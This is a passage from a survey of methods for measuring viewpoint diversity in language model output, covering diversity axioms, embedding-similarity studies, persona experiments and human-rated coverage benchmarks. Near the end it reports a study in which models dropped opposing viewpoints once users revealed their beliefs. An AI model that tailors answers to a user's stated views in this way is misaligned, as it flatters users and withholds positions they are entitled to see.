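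The counterexamples for the similarity-weighted measures use three points on a circle, with the cosine of the angle between two points as their similarity. Moving the third point further from both of the others lowers the Vendi Score from 1.941 to 1.916. In the counterexample for Leinster and Cobbold's measure, the middle point starts 1.1 radians from the first and 0.4 from the third. Turning it into a copy of the third should lower diversity, but at order 2 the value rises from 1.53 to 1.70. This happens because the move makes the middle point much less similar to the first and only slightly more similar to the third, which was already close.

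Pasarkar and Dieng list monotonicity as a property that Vendi Scores share with Hill numbers. The circle example contradicts this for order 1. *PLDiv* (2026), which proposes a rival measure, also reports that the Vendi Score is not monotonic in general.

The problem in that example can also occur without negative cosines. Suppose one response supports a ban, another opposes it, and a third proposes a compromise that has a similarity of 0.7 to each of the others. If the similarity between the two opposed responses rises from 0 to 0.3, the Vendi Score of order 1 rises from 1.93 to 2.07, even though no two responses have become less similar. At order 2 the score falls, as it should, from 1.81 to 1.75.

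### What it costs to satisfy all three

Mironov and Prokhorenkova constructed two measures that satisfy the axioms. For each group size from 2 to *n*, MultiDimVolume finds the group with the largest product of pairwise distances, then adds up these products. For each distance *t*, IntegralMaxClique finds the largest group whose members are all at least *t* apart and adds up the distances within it, then integrates these sums over all values of *t*.

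Both are NP-hard, so every known method for computing them exactly can become extremely slow as the number of responses grows. This isn't a problem for ten responses, where MultiDimVolume requires checking only 1,013 groups, but 100 responses would require checking about 10³⁰.

If distance is 1 minus similarity, MultiDimVolume is 1 for Sample C and 1.75 for Sample B. Sample B's total is the sum of 1 from the best pair, 0.5 from the best group of three and 0.25 from the group of all four viewpoints.

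Whether a measure can satisfy the axioms for all possible distances and still be practical to compute remains an open problem. Ban, Roh and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Kernel Diversity*, solved a restricted version, for objects that are points in ordinary Euclidean space. Their measure places a mound of volume 1 over each point and calculates the volume that the mounds cover together. Two points a distance *r* apart have a diversity of

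1 + r / √(r² + 4σ²)

The width σ sets how far apart two points must be to count as different. If σ equals the distance between them, the two count as 1.45 points, and if σ is half the distance, they count as 1.71. Ban and colleagues give exact methods for up to three dimensions. For embeddings, which have far more dimensions, a random sampling method can get as close to the true value as the user wants, in time that grows in proportion to the number of points and dimensions. MultiDimVolume and IntegralMaxClique are NP-hard even for points in Euclidean space.

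### Whether the axioms suit viewpoints

Monotonicity and continuity are reasonable properties for a measure of viewpoint diversity. If two positions in a set move further apart, the set should not count as less diverse, and a slight change in one rating should not change the result much.

Mironov and Prokhorenkova prove that a measure with both uniqueness and continuity cannot depend on which objects have duplicates. If 100 responses express four viewpoints, the score must be the same whether the split is 97, 1, 1, 1 or 25, 25, 25, 25. They consider this natural because a duplicate covers nothing new. No measure of evenness can meet this requirement, so accepting the axioms in effect means choosing order 0 in the dispute over how to weight rare and common kinds.

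The axioms also don't cover changes in the number of responses. In *An axiomatic approach to diversity*, Dowden (2018) requires that adding any new item raise diversity and that adding a copy leave it unchanged. According to *Selecting a Maximum Solow-Polasky Diversity Subset in General Metric Spaces Is NP-hard* (2026), Solow and Polasky had already discussed a similar property for biodiversity. The three similarity-weighted measures can violate Dowden's requirements. The sample in the table starts with one response for a ban and one against it, then gains a third.

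| Measure | Two opposed responses | Plus a copy of one | Plus a viewpoint 0.9 similar to one | Plus a compromise 0.6 similar to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao's quadratic entropy | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Leinster–Cobbold, order 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.05 | 1.70 |
| Leinster–Cobbold, order 1 | 2.00 | 1.89 | 1.96 | 1.69 |
| Vendi, order 1 | 2.00 | 1.89 | 2.16 | 2.26 |

When the third response is close to one of the others, it is reasonable for the value to fall from 2.00 to 1.96, because two of the three responses now support the same side and the sample has lost more balance than it has gained in variety. A copy would have lowered the value further, to 1.89, because it would have added no new viewpoint.

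*Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (Nielsen, Pasarkar and colleagues, 2025) shows a related effect in simulations of a new virus variant spreading through a varied population of 100. When the variant differed from an existing virus by one mutation, the Vendi Score of order 1 tended to fall as copies of the variant replaced other viruses, and scores of very low order fell steadily. The population was becoming more uniform even though the variant was new. A model that devotes a growing share of its responses to one new argument could show the same pattern.

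The formula's treatment of the compromise is harder to defend. The compromise expresses a position that neither of the other responses does, yet adding it lowers the Leinster–Cobbold value at both orders in the table, and by more than adding a copy would. The value falls because the compromise is fairly similar to all the other responses. A developer who trained a model to maximise this value, or quadratic entropy, would reward it for replacing compromises with repeats of the opposed positions. That would be a serious fault on a contested question, because a position both sides could accept may be the most useful one to include.

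The Vendi Score rises to 2.26 in this case, but it is not always reliable. In another of Mironov and Prokhorenkova's circle examples, where all three points are already very similar, replacing the middle one with a copy of another raises the score from 1.19 to 1.23.

Whether a new viewpoint may lower the score depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that a model represents many viewpoints, adding one should never lower the score, however close it is to the others. But if the claim is about how widely a typical set of responses spreads, the score can reasonably fall when a close viewpoint displaces a distant one. Requirements that each seem natural may also conflict. Dowden considered requiring that, for a given total distance to the existing items, a new item add more diversity when it is equally far from all of them. In its general form, this requirement contradicts three of his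 other axioms.

### Who sets the similarity values

None of these formulas can determine how alike two viewpoints are. Someone who opposes a ban may consider the clean-air and safety arguments much the same, while a campaigner may consider them quite different. The table shows how Sample B's scores change if only the similarity between these two arguments changes. Sample C does not contain the safety argument, so its scores stay at 0.50, 2 and 2.

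| Similarity of clean air and safety | Rao's quadratic entropy | Leinster–Cobbold, order 1 | Vendi, order 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 2.12 | 2.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 1.94 | 2.35 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 1.81 | 2.12 |

The campaigner would find B more diverse than C using Leinster and Cobbold's measure at order 1, and the opponent would find the reverse. The ranking changes at a similarity of about 0.38 with that measure, whereas B stays ahead until about 0.90 with the Vendi Score.

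Leinster and Cobbold anticipated the objection that this makes diversity subjective, and accepted it, because one community can be more diverse than another genetically but less diverse in what its species do. In their example, strains of the malaria parasite look almost identical when their whole genomes are compared, but someone studying the immune response needs to compare only the part of the genome that affects it. The equivalent mistake for viewpoints is to compare whole texts when only a few words state the position. Many researchers measure similarity as the cosine of two embeddings. If that cosine were 0.91 for Sample C's opposed viewpoints, their Leinster–Cobbold value would fall from 2 to 1.05.

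A more explicit method is to record each viewpoint's stance on several concepts, as Tarvirdians and colleagues did for hunting, and count the concepts on which two viewpoints differ. This count is a distance *d*, which has to be converted to a similarity. Leinster and Cobbold suggest e^(−ud), where the user chooses *u*. Two viewpoints that differ on one concept then have a similarity of 0.61 with u = 0.5 and 0.37 with u = 1. Leinster and Cobbold recommend plotting diversity against both *q* and *u* instead of choosing one value. The concepts may also deserve different weights. Nielsen and colleagues counted all mutations equally for simplicity, but note that some matter more than others.

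Raters from both sides of a dispute could supply the similarity values, and their disagreements would give a range to test. Some rankings hold across the whole range. For example, if opposite sides have a similarity of 0, quadratic entropy ranks C above B for every same-side similarity from 0 to 1, so the raters would not need to agree on same-side similarity for that comparison.

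## What embedding studies show within and between models

In large studies of model output, researchers usually turn each response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculate how similar two responses are from their embeddings instead of asking people. This lets them compare millions of pairs, but the results depend on which features of a text the embedding reflects.

### Why opposed statements can be close together

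Most studies use cosine similarity. For two embeddings *a* and *b*, it is

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢ bᵢ / (√(Σ aᵢ²) × √(Σ bᵢ²))

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Researchers often use 1 minus this value as a distance.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, none with a simple meaning. An invented example with three numbers shows how reversing a stance can change an embedding very little.

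| Text | Cars | Schools | Stance on a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ban cars downtown" | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| "Allow cars downtown" | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| "Ban phones in schools" | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The two statements about cars have a cosine of (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, although they are opposites. The two calls for a ban have a cosine of only 0.1 because they are about different subjects.

Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, gave three embedding models requests that each consisted of a claim and an instruction to find arguments for or against it. They then retrieved the arguments with the highest cosine similarity to each request. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the best of the three models, 39.7% of the arguments retrieved in one test were about the right claim but took the wrong side. Arguments picked at random from an evenly divided collection about the claim would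 take the wrong side about 50% of the time.

In another test, words were deleted from the requests one at a time. Deleting the word that specifies the stance should make a request more similar to arguments on the wrong side, but the cosine similarity rose by only 0.036 on average. Words in the claim accounted for 75% of the model's total sensitivity to deletions.

Training the model on examples from both sides cut the share of wrong-side arguments to 2%, but it also made the model worse at matching the subject. In a test with arguments written by GPT-5, the share of retrieved arguments that took the right side but addressed a different claim rose from 5.6% to 12.9%.

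Sparacino and colleagues showed that ordinary embeddings can reflect a text's subject much more strongly than its stance. Responses that argue both sides of one question may therefore look uniform, while responses that support one side for many different reasons may look varied. Because the study compared requests with arguments, its results do not show how similar two opposing arguments typically are.

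### Splitting diversity into two parts

Suppose researchers pool responses from two models and find an even split for and against a car ban. They cannot tell from the split alone whether each model argues both sides or only one. Ecologists have the same problem when they pool species counts from several sites. Robert Whittaker divided total diversity (gamma) into diversity within sites (alpha) and between them (beta).

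| Case | Model 1: for, against | Model 2: for, against | Within models | Between models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each model has one view | 10, 0 | 0, 10 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Each model mixes both views | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The values are effective numbers of order 1, and the total is the product of the other two. When each of the two models has a single, different view, a person has to consult both to see both views, because asking one model repeatedly only returns the same view. When both models mix the views, consulting the second adds no new ones.

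Rao's quadratic entropy splits total diversity into within-model and between-model parts that add rather than multiply. If two models together express two opposite views equally often, and opposite views have a difference of 1, the total is 0.5. All of it lies between the models when each expresses only one view, and within them when each expresses both equally often. The same decomposition works for embeddings if the difference between two responses is 1 minus their cosine similarity and every model contributes the same number of responses.

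### The "Artificial Hivemind"

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that current models have little diversity of either kind. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with chatbots, and selected 100 for their main tests. They drew 50 responses to each request from more than 70 models at a temperature of 1 and compared them using an OpenAI embedding model.

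To measure repetition within a model, one study averaged the cosine similarity between embeddings over all pairs of the model's 50 responses to a request. The average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Randomly paired responses from the whole collection, most of which answered different requests, had a similarity between 0.1 and 0.2.

Responses from different models were also similar. The average cosine similarity between two models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, used several of the same phrases to advertise a range of phone cases. Two Qwen models gave exactly the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

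In another test, Jiang and colleagues pooled the responses of 25 models to each request and picked the 50 most similar. On average, these came from about eight different models, whereas all 50 could have come from one if every model had its own distinctive answer.

In the best-known example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time. A two-dimensional plot of their responses shows a large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

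Jiang and colleagues also tried min-p sampling, which excludes more unlikely tokens when the model gives its top token a higher probability. They report that with it, at a temperature of 2, 61.2% of pairs still had a cosine similarity above 0.8. They concluded that developers need to change how they train models, because adjusting the sampling was not enough.

### Different ideas with similar embeddings

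Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that a cosine similarity of 0.8 is high only relative to a baseline, and that responses to different requests are a poor baseline. Two metaphors about time can score as more similar than a metaphor about time and a phone-case advertisement even if the metaphors express different ideas, because they share a subject, a format and a style.

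They therefore measured how similar responses are when they answer the same request with different ideas, using responses from 43 models that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. For each of 15 requests, the language model Claude Fable 5 sorted 100 responses by their main idea. For 50 requests, they instead grouped the responses by clustering their embeddings. Clustering is partly circular because it uses the same embeddings to separate the responses and to measure their similarity, but the two methods gave similar results.

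| Pairs of responses | Median cosine | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | Not reported | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (language model) | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same request, different ideas (clustering) | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same request, Jiang and colleagues' min-p test | Not reported | 81% | 61% |

A cosine above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two responses share an idea. Schaeffer and colleagues also tested how well cosine similarity separates pairs that share an idea from pairs that do not. When they compared one pair of each kind, the pair that shared an idea typically had the higher cosine about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

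Some of the original effect remains. Pairs in the min-p test exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, as would be expected if many of the min-p pairs shared an idea.

The result for the 50 most similar responses also lacks a good baseline. If each model had its own distinctive answer, those responses would be expected to come from one model, not eight. A random draw of 50 responses from the pool would include about 22 of the 25 models, since each model has a 12.5% chance of being left out. Eight is closer to one than to 22, but nobody knows how many models to expect if all 25 were diverse and answered the same request.

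### One metaphor and a long tail

Schaeffer and colleagues also tested the claim about two groups of metaphors. They asked 15 mostly newer models for metaphors about time and 11 other topics, collecting 50 responses per model on each topic.

A two-dimensional plot of the embeddings kept only 25% to 41% of the variance in the new responses, depending on the topic and embedding model, and about 18% in the original ones. Clustering the more detailed embeddings did not establish how many groups there were. Three methods found 4, 5 and 42 clusters in the original responses, and two of those methods found exactly two clusters when the researchers deliberately chose coarse settings.

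Labels based on the text gave a clearer result. Claude Fable 5 recorded everything each response compared time to. Of the 750 new responses, 80.5% compared time to a river, 18.4% to a sculptor, 16.4% to a pickpocket and 13.6% to a weaver. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some responses used several metaphors. Many rarer metaphors also appeared, including a glacier and a candle.

Much of that tail came from five models that often answered with a list. Of the 617 responses that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river. They contained 11 different metaphors, but the effective number of metaphors was about 1.9 at order 1 and 1.4 at order 2. In the original responses, 90.2% used the river and only 3.3% used weaving.

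Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the responses are concentrated but dispute that they form two main groups. They are right about the groups, but their labels show even more concentration than two equal groups would, since one metaphor dominates and no other comes close. How the responses are described matters because the rarer metaphors already appear without any change to the models, so better prompts might bring them out more often.

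Time was also an unusually favourable example for the original claim. Responses about time from the same model had an average cosine similarity of 0.85, the highest of the 12 topics, compared with 0.74 for food. When Claude Fable 5 sorted responses by main idea, the most common idea accounted for 68% of the sampled responses about time and 23% of those about nature.

In the new responses, 44% of the variation lay between models. Averaged over all 12 topics, quadratic entropy was 0.341 for the pooled responses and 0.191 within models, which leaves 0.150 between models. Two responses from the same model had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, compared with about 0.65 for two from different models. The models were therefore clearly distinguishable in these embeddings, although some of the difference may come from format, since some models wrote lists and others did not.

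### Does a different prompt produce more ideas?

Jiang and colleagues tested a different sampling method but not different prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues added five prompt variations, such as telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, or asking it to avoid the metaphor most models would choose.

One measure was effective rank, the effective number of directions in which the embeddings vary. It is calculated like a Hill number of order 1, using each direction's share of the variance. The poet prompt raised it from 43.7 to 120.2 for the pooled responses. Quadratic entropy rose proportionally less, from 0.341 to 0.443. The poet prompt made responses about a quarter shorter, so longer responses do not explain the increase.

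Effective rank nearly tripled with the poet prompt, but the number of ideas did not clearly increase. Claude Fable 5 sorted samples of 100 responses by idea, and the researchers counted only ideas that at least ten responses shared. The effective number of ideas averaged 3.3 with the original prompt and 4.0 with the poet prompt, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The prompts may still have produced new ideas. The share of responses that did not fit any counted idea rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Some of these may have contained new ideas that were too rare to count, while others may have been merely odd. The most common idea also fell from 48% to about 34% of the classified responses.

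Effective rank also measures how many directions responses vary in without accounting for how far apart they are. Of the 12 topics, time was the least diverse by average distance within models but the second most diverse by effective rank. Most responses about time were close together around the river metaphor, but their small differences pointed in many directions.

### What the dispute leaves open

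Jiang and colleagues' measurements of repetition appear sound. In the newer models, responses from the same model had an average cosine similarity of 0.805, close to the original result, and the text labels confirm that one metaphor dominates. Schaeffer and colleagues show that much of this similarity comes from answering the same request, and that the published thresholds cannot separate shared ideas from shared subjects and formats. They also show that developers don't necessarily have to change training just because one sampling method failed.

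Neither study shows whether models are less varied than people. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so a group of human writers might also use it often. A comparison would require human responses to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdworkers but did not report it as a baseline, because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

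Human responses would also improve the comparison between different ideas. The values of 0.70 and 0.72 come from model responses, which may share a style. If human responses with different ideas were less alike, the remaining effect would look larger.

A later version of *Artificial Hivemind* is more cautious than the text Schaeffer and colleagues quote. The quoted text says the metaphors "form just two primary clusters", while the later version describes "two visually prominent regions" in a two-dimensional plot. The later version also states that randomly paired responses are not a matched baseline, and it calls changes to sampling and similar methods "an important part of the solution", alongside changes to training. It does not mention the critique, so it is unclear whether the revisions are a response.

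Most of this evidence has little to do with viewpoints, because a person can describe time as both a river and a thief without contradiction. A model could use the same metaphor in every response and still represent many positions on a car ban, or it could vary its metaphors and always support the ban.

### Personas, temperature and conversation formats

Yao's experiment measures viewpoints more directly because it used 100 questions that invite opinions and compared the opinions extracted from the responses instead of the whole responses. It varied both the description of the person the model should imitate and the format of the conversation to separate their effects.

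The persona descriptions ranged from none to a biography of about 150 words, with 20 personas at each level of detail. In the simplest format, the model answered once. In an interview format, it answered and then responded to two neutral follow-up questions. In a discussion format, five personas spoke over three rounds and could read one another's contributions.

Yao converted the extracted opinions to embeddings and averaged the cosine distance over all pairs. The table shows the results for single answers.

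| Model | No persona | Occupation only | With basic demographics | Full biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.598 | 0.666 | 0.685 | 0.702 |
| Gemini | 0.629 | 0.713 | 0.694 | 0.722 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.577 | 0.610 | 0.580 | 0.597 |
| Grok | 0.626 | 0.654 | 0.651 | 0.665 |
| Kimi | 0.623 | 0.708 | 0.683 | 0.705 |
| Llama | 0.535 | 0.576 | 0.595 | 0.616 |
| Qwen | 0.607 | 0.683 | 0.676 | 0.695 |

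Giving the model a one-sentence occupation raised the average distance by 0.028 to 0.085. In every model, this was at least half the increase from a full biography. For Kimi and GPT-5.4-mini, the biography raised it less than the occupation did. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 added only 0.001 to 0.004 in the five models tested, and telling the model to consider diverse perspectives added at most 0.015.

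The models expressed fewer opinions when they had a persona. For single answers, the average fell from 338 opinions per question without a persona to 204 with a full biography, so the increase in variety did not come from having more opinions to compare. In samples of equal size, answers with the biographies still had 13% to 61% more clusters of opinions than answers without a persona.

### Did each format produce different opinions?

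Yao compared formats by calculating what share of the opinion clusters in one had no close match in the other. When the interview and discussion formats used the same five biographies, an average of 79% of the clusters had no match. Two random halves of the opinions from a single condition without personas differed by about 30%. Yao subtracted this baseline and concluded that about half of the clusters in each format were really absent from the other.

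That baseline is probably too low. It came from DeepSeek's responses without personas, which gave about 160 relatively similar opinions per question in each half. Personas spread the opinions out, so two limited samples are less likely to overlap even when they come from the same source. When Yao divided the 20 biographies into random groups of five and compared the groups within the single-answer format, 59% to 82% of the clusters had no match. This is close to the difference between formats, although changing the people in a group also changes its opinions.

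Comparisons without personas also show more overlap. Between 25% and 50% of the clusters from single answers had no match in the interviews, not far from the 30% baseline. Between 46% and 72% of the interview clusters had no match in the single answers, so the interviews seem to have added opinions while repeating many from the single answers. Two separate runs of one format with the same five people would be a better baseline for comparing the formats.

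The clusters also depend on the similarity threshold, which Yao set at a cosine of 0.65. For DeepSeek's single answers without personas, raising the threshold from 0.55 to 0.75 increased the average number of clusters per question from 61 to 183.

The experiment gives good evidence that changing the format changes the content of a model's answers, and combining formats is a sensible way to look for more viewpoints. It does not show that half of the viewpoints in each format are missing from the other.

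### From distant opinions to distinct viewpoints

Extracting opinions does not make the embeddings any better at recognising stance, so two opposed opinions about cars may still be close together.

This may explain a surprising result from another test. Yao gave five personas the same first round of discussion, then changed the instructions for the remaining two rounds. Asking the personas to bring out genuine disagreements produced 120 opinions per question, compared with 72 under neutral instructions, but the average distance fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.716. Yao suggests that rebuttals stay on the same subject as the points they answer. If so, the new opinions could include many opposing positions that the embeddings placed close together. The measure did respond somewhat to disagreement, since asking the personas to agree reduced the distance further, to 0.690.

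Embedding distance can also overstate differences in viewpoint. One answer about why some men are uncomfortable with assertive women, generated without a persona, was that people often mistake assertiveness for aggression. An answer generated with a persona was that classmates call confident girls "bossy" and confident boys "leaders". The second is more personal and concrete, but both could support the view that people judge assertive women unfairly. Personas may increase the distance between opinions partly by adding such details.

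Yao repeated the analysis for two of the models with other embedding models and got similar rankings of the conditions, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.96. The results therefore do not depend on one company's embeddings, but they could still reflect a weakness that embedding models share. One of the alternatives was Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which returned many arguments on the wrong side in Sparacino and colleagues' test.

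An example that Yao prints makes the finding about temperature more convincing than the small change in distance alone would. The answers at the two temperatures begin with almost the same sentences, so they express the same opinions. The effect of an occupation is large enough, and consistent enough across models, to show that the content of the answers changed. It is unclear how much of that change was new positions and how much was new examples and reasons.

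Yao also asked people to judge which of two responses contained a broader range of viewpoints, ignoring differences in style or biographical detail. They favoured the occupation alone in 38% of 84 judgements and basic demographics in 29%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Two people who judged the same pair gave the same answer only 52% of the time.

People judged the response with only an occupation broader in 44% of cases and the one with a full biography broader in 27%, although full biographies had produced slightly larger average embedding distances in most models. That difference was not statistically significant either, and people compared single responses while the distances described whole sets. Yao does not treat the study as a validation of the distance measure. The judges also did not compare responses with and without an occupation, although adding an occupation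 increased the distances most.

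## Checking output against the viewpoints people hold

Entropy, Hill numbers and embedding distances cannot show that Sample B lacks a viewpoint people hold, because they are calculated only from the sample.

They also give higher scores for nonsense. Suppose one of Sample B's seven clean-air responses argued instead for banning cars because wheels bring bad luck. Richness would rise from 4 to 5, just as it would if the response had argued for exempting residents. Wu and Bodhwani make a similar point about entropy, which can be high because people really disagree or because the model is uncertain in ways that no human opinion supports. To tell these cases apart, researchers need a list of the viewpoints people hold.

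### Coverage and validity

Let G be the set of viewpoints in a model's output and R the reference list. Viewpoint coverage is the share of the list that appears in the output. Validity is the share of the output's viewpoints that appear on the list:

Coverage = |G ∩ R| / |R|

Validity = |G ∩ R| / |G|

The vertical bars mean "number of", and G ∩ R contains the viewpoints found in both sets. Search engine researchers call these two scores recall and precision. With all five car-ban viewpoints as the reference, the samples compare as follows.

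| Output | Viewpoints | Coverage | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample A | 1 | 1/5 | 1/1 |
| Sample B | 4 | 4/5 | 4/4 |
| Sample C | 2 | 2/5 | 2/2 |
| Sample B, with one clean-air response changed to exemptions | 5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| Sample B, with one clean-air response changed to unlucky wheels | 5 | 4/5 | 4/5 |

A model can easily do well on one score and badly on the other. A model that argued for every conceivable position would have coverage of 1 but very low validity, while Sample A has perfect validity with only one viewpoint.

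Coverage also depends on how many responses are pooled, and the table pools ten. Each response expresses a single viewpoint, so the average coverage per response is 1/5 in all three samples. Overton pluralism is a property of one response, so measuring it requires the average per response. Pooled coverage measures the share of viewpoints that a large group of users could find between them. Like a Hill number of order 0, it does not account for how often each viewpoint appears.

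### Asking people whether a response represents them

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) built the OvertonBench benchmark from the opinions of 1,208 people in the United States. The participants matched the national population in age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Of the 60 questions, 15 were about political topics such as gun control and tariffs, and 45 were about values and everyday life, such as whether piracy is theft and whether families should always stick together.

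Each participant answered three questions. For each one, they

1. wrote a short statement of their own view;
2. read responses from eight models and rated each from 1 to 5 on the question "To what extent is your perspective represented in this response?";
3. voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by others.

The researchers then grouped people who had voted alike, using a method adapted from Polis, a system for mapping opinions in public consultations. Software chose the number of groups for each question, with an average of 9.6 groups for the political questions and 7.1 for the rest. Each group stands for one viewpoint. A response covers a viewpoint if the group's mean rating of it is at least 4 ("mostly represented"). A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all questions.

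This method does not need an embedding or a language model to decide which opinions are the same. Participants approved of 85% of the statements by members of their own group and disapproved of 6%. For statements by people outside it, they approved of 49% and disapproved of 38%. Some of this difference arises because the same votes determined the groups.

The table shows the scores, statistically adjusted for each question's difficulty. The weighted score counts each viewpoint in proportion to the number of participants who hold it.

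| Model | All questions | All questions, weighted | Political | Values and everyday life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.530 | 0.219 | 0.492 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.404 | 0.440 | 0.309 | 0.433 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.397 | 0.519 | 0.289 | 0.433 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.397 | 0.492 | 0.268 | 0.442 |
| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.486 | 0.358 | 0.395 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.442 | 0.226 | 0.445 |
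| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.384 | 0.484 | 0.261 | 0.427 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.350 | 0.429 | 0.282 | 0.367 |

On average, a response represented about four in ten viewpoints. A response that represented exactly one viewpoint per question would score 0.169. The models' overall scores were close together, and only Gemma's differed significantly from the average. The best model depended on the subject. On the political questions, o4-mini came first and DeepSeek V3 came last. On the other questions, DeepSeek V3 came first and o4-mini came second to last.

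If a viewpoint counts as covered when any of the eight models covers it, the score rises to 0.687. Nearly a third of the viewpoints were therefore missing from all eight responses. Even this pooled score may be too favourable, because ratings are noisy and each group had eight chances to give a high one.

### Gun control and the weight of a viewpoint

One question asked whether the government should tighten gun control or protect broad rights to own guns. The votes produced six viewpoints, and o4-mini's response covered two of them. About 61% of participants held the first, that stricter laws would reduce violence, and about 5% held the second, which accepts regulation but affirms gun rights. The response's unweighted coverage is 2/6 = 0.33, but its coverage weighted by the share of participants who held each viewpoint is about 0.66.

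The other seven models covered none of the six, though they may still have mentioned them. A response that gives each side a sentence or two may leave every group feeling only partly represented, and a mean rating of 3.9 counts the same as a mean rating of 1. Poole-Dayan and colleagues repeated the analysis with thresholds as low as 3.6. The same three models stayed at the top, but the median rank correlation with the original order was only 0.64, meaning five of the 28 pairs of models switched order.

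The unweighted score can also depend on very few people. On a question about Russia as an ally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick each covered four of eight viewpoints and scored 0.5. By the published shares, 51 of the 59 participants held the viewpoints that Llama covered. Only four held those that Claude covered, one person for each viewpoint, so the "group mean" for each is one person's rating. The weighted scores are 0.86 for Llama and 0.07 for Claude.

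A response that represented only the most common viewpoint on each question would have a weighted score of 0.524. Seven of the eight models scored below that, often failing to represent even the largest group. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because members of a large group disagree more about whether a response represents them, which makes a mean of 4 harder to reach.

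### Coverage and political slant

Seven of the models and all 15 political questions also appear in Model Slant, an earlier study in which people compared pairs of responses for political bias. A slant score of 0 means a model seems neutral, and a negative score means it seems to favour Democratic positions. All seven had negative scores.

Models that seemed to lean further towards the Democrats tended to cover more viewpoints. The correlation between slant score and OvertonScore was −0.41, and all the slant scores were below 0, with lower scores indicating a stronger Democratic slant. For example, o4-mini had the highest coverage on these questions and ranked as the second most slanted model in Model Slant.

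Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest a plausible explanation: a generic centrist answer can seem neutral while representing hardly anyone's view. But seven models are too few to establish a trend. If there were no relationship, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would occur more than a third of the time. The result still shows that neutrality and coverage are different properties, since a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

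### Replacing the participants with a judge

A study of this size is too slow and expensive to repeat for every new model, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict how each participant would rate a response. Gemini was given the participant's written statement and their ratings of other responses to the same question. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.66 points on average, only slightly better than the 0.70 error from averaging the participant's other ratings.

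The researchers report an average rank correlation of 0.88 between the models' scores based on human ratings and those based on the judge's predictions. That test replaced the human ratings of only one of the eight models at a time, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. Ranking all eight models by the judge-based scores printed in the paper gives a correlation of only 0.26 with the human ranking, mainly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks first on the judge-based scores and seventh on the human ones. Without Claude, the correlation is 0.68.

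On the political questions, the judge also scored three models newer than the eight in the human study: Grok-4 (0.348), GPT-5.1 (0.327) and Gemini 3 Pro (0.188). The highest score was still o4-mini's, at 0.362. The top three scores differ by less than the judge's error for Claude (0.10), so their order is uncertain. All eleven models date from 2025 or earlier, and their scores may not apply to the models of late 2026.

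### References from websites and creative tasks

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) takes viewpoints from Reddit instead of a survey. Its method, PluralEval, splits the comments in about 1,200 discussion threads into single opinions, groups those opinions and summarises each group as one viewpoint. A language model then judges which of these viewpoints a response expresses.

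One study found that models covered fewer viewpoints when users revealed their own beliefs, because the models tended to leave out opposing ones. In a related test, GPT-4.1's accuracy at picking the more popular of two opinions about personal disputes fell from 77.4% to 71.2% when the prompt included a user's belief. Checking output against a reference list shows which viewpoints disappeared, whereas a diversity score would show only that variety had fallen.

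When reviewers asked how reliable the matching was, Mundada and colleagues replied that two people had checked 100 of the judge's decisions and that the judge agreed with them 80% of the time. In most of the errors, the judge was too lenient and accepted an opinion that was on the same topic as the listed one but differed slightly from it. If the judge found a match in half of the 100 decisions and nearly all of its errors were lenient, close to 40% of those matches were wrong. The researchers argue that this does not affect comparisons because the judge is lenient towards every model. But a model that mentions many topics without taking clear positions would benefit more than others.

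Any such judge must be able to recognise which viewpoints a text contains, and *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) tested this skill. The researchers took 762 opinions on 100 topics from Kialo, a debating website that arranges arguments for and against each claim. GPT-4o rewrote each opinion in five ways, in the style of Reddit comments. The researchers then combined several of these texts into a paragraph and asked 12 models how many different opinions it contained.

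The best model, QwQ-32B, gave the exact number of opinions 36.2% of the time, compared with 44.0% for people. On 47 paragraphs that every model got wrong, 71.5% of the answers were too high because the models had counted different wordings as different opinions. Newer models may do better, but the human result suggests that the task itself is ambiguous. For example, one text argued that trophy hunting pays for conservation and supports nearby villages. It was based on the opinion that hunting helps conservation, but Kialo lists the benefit to local communities as a separate opinion.

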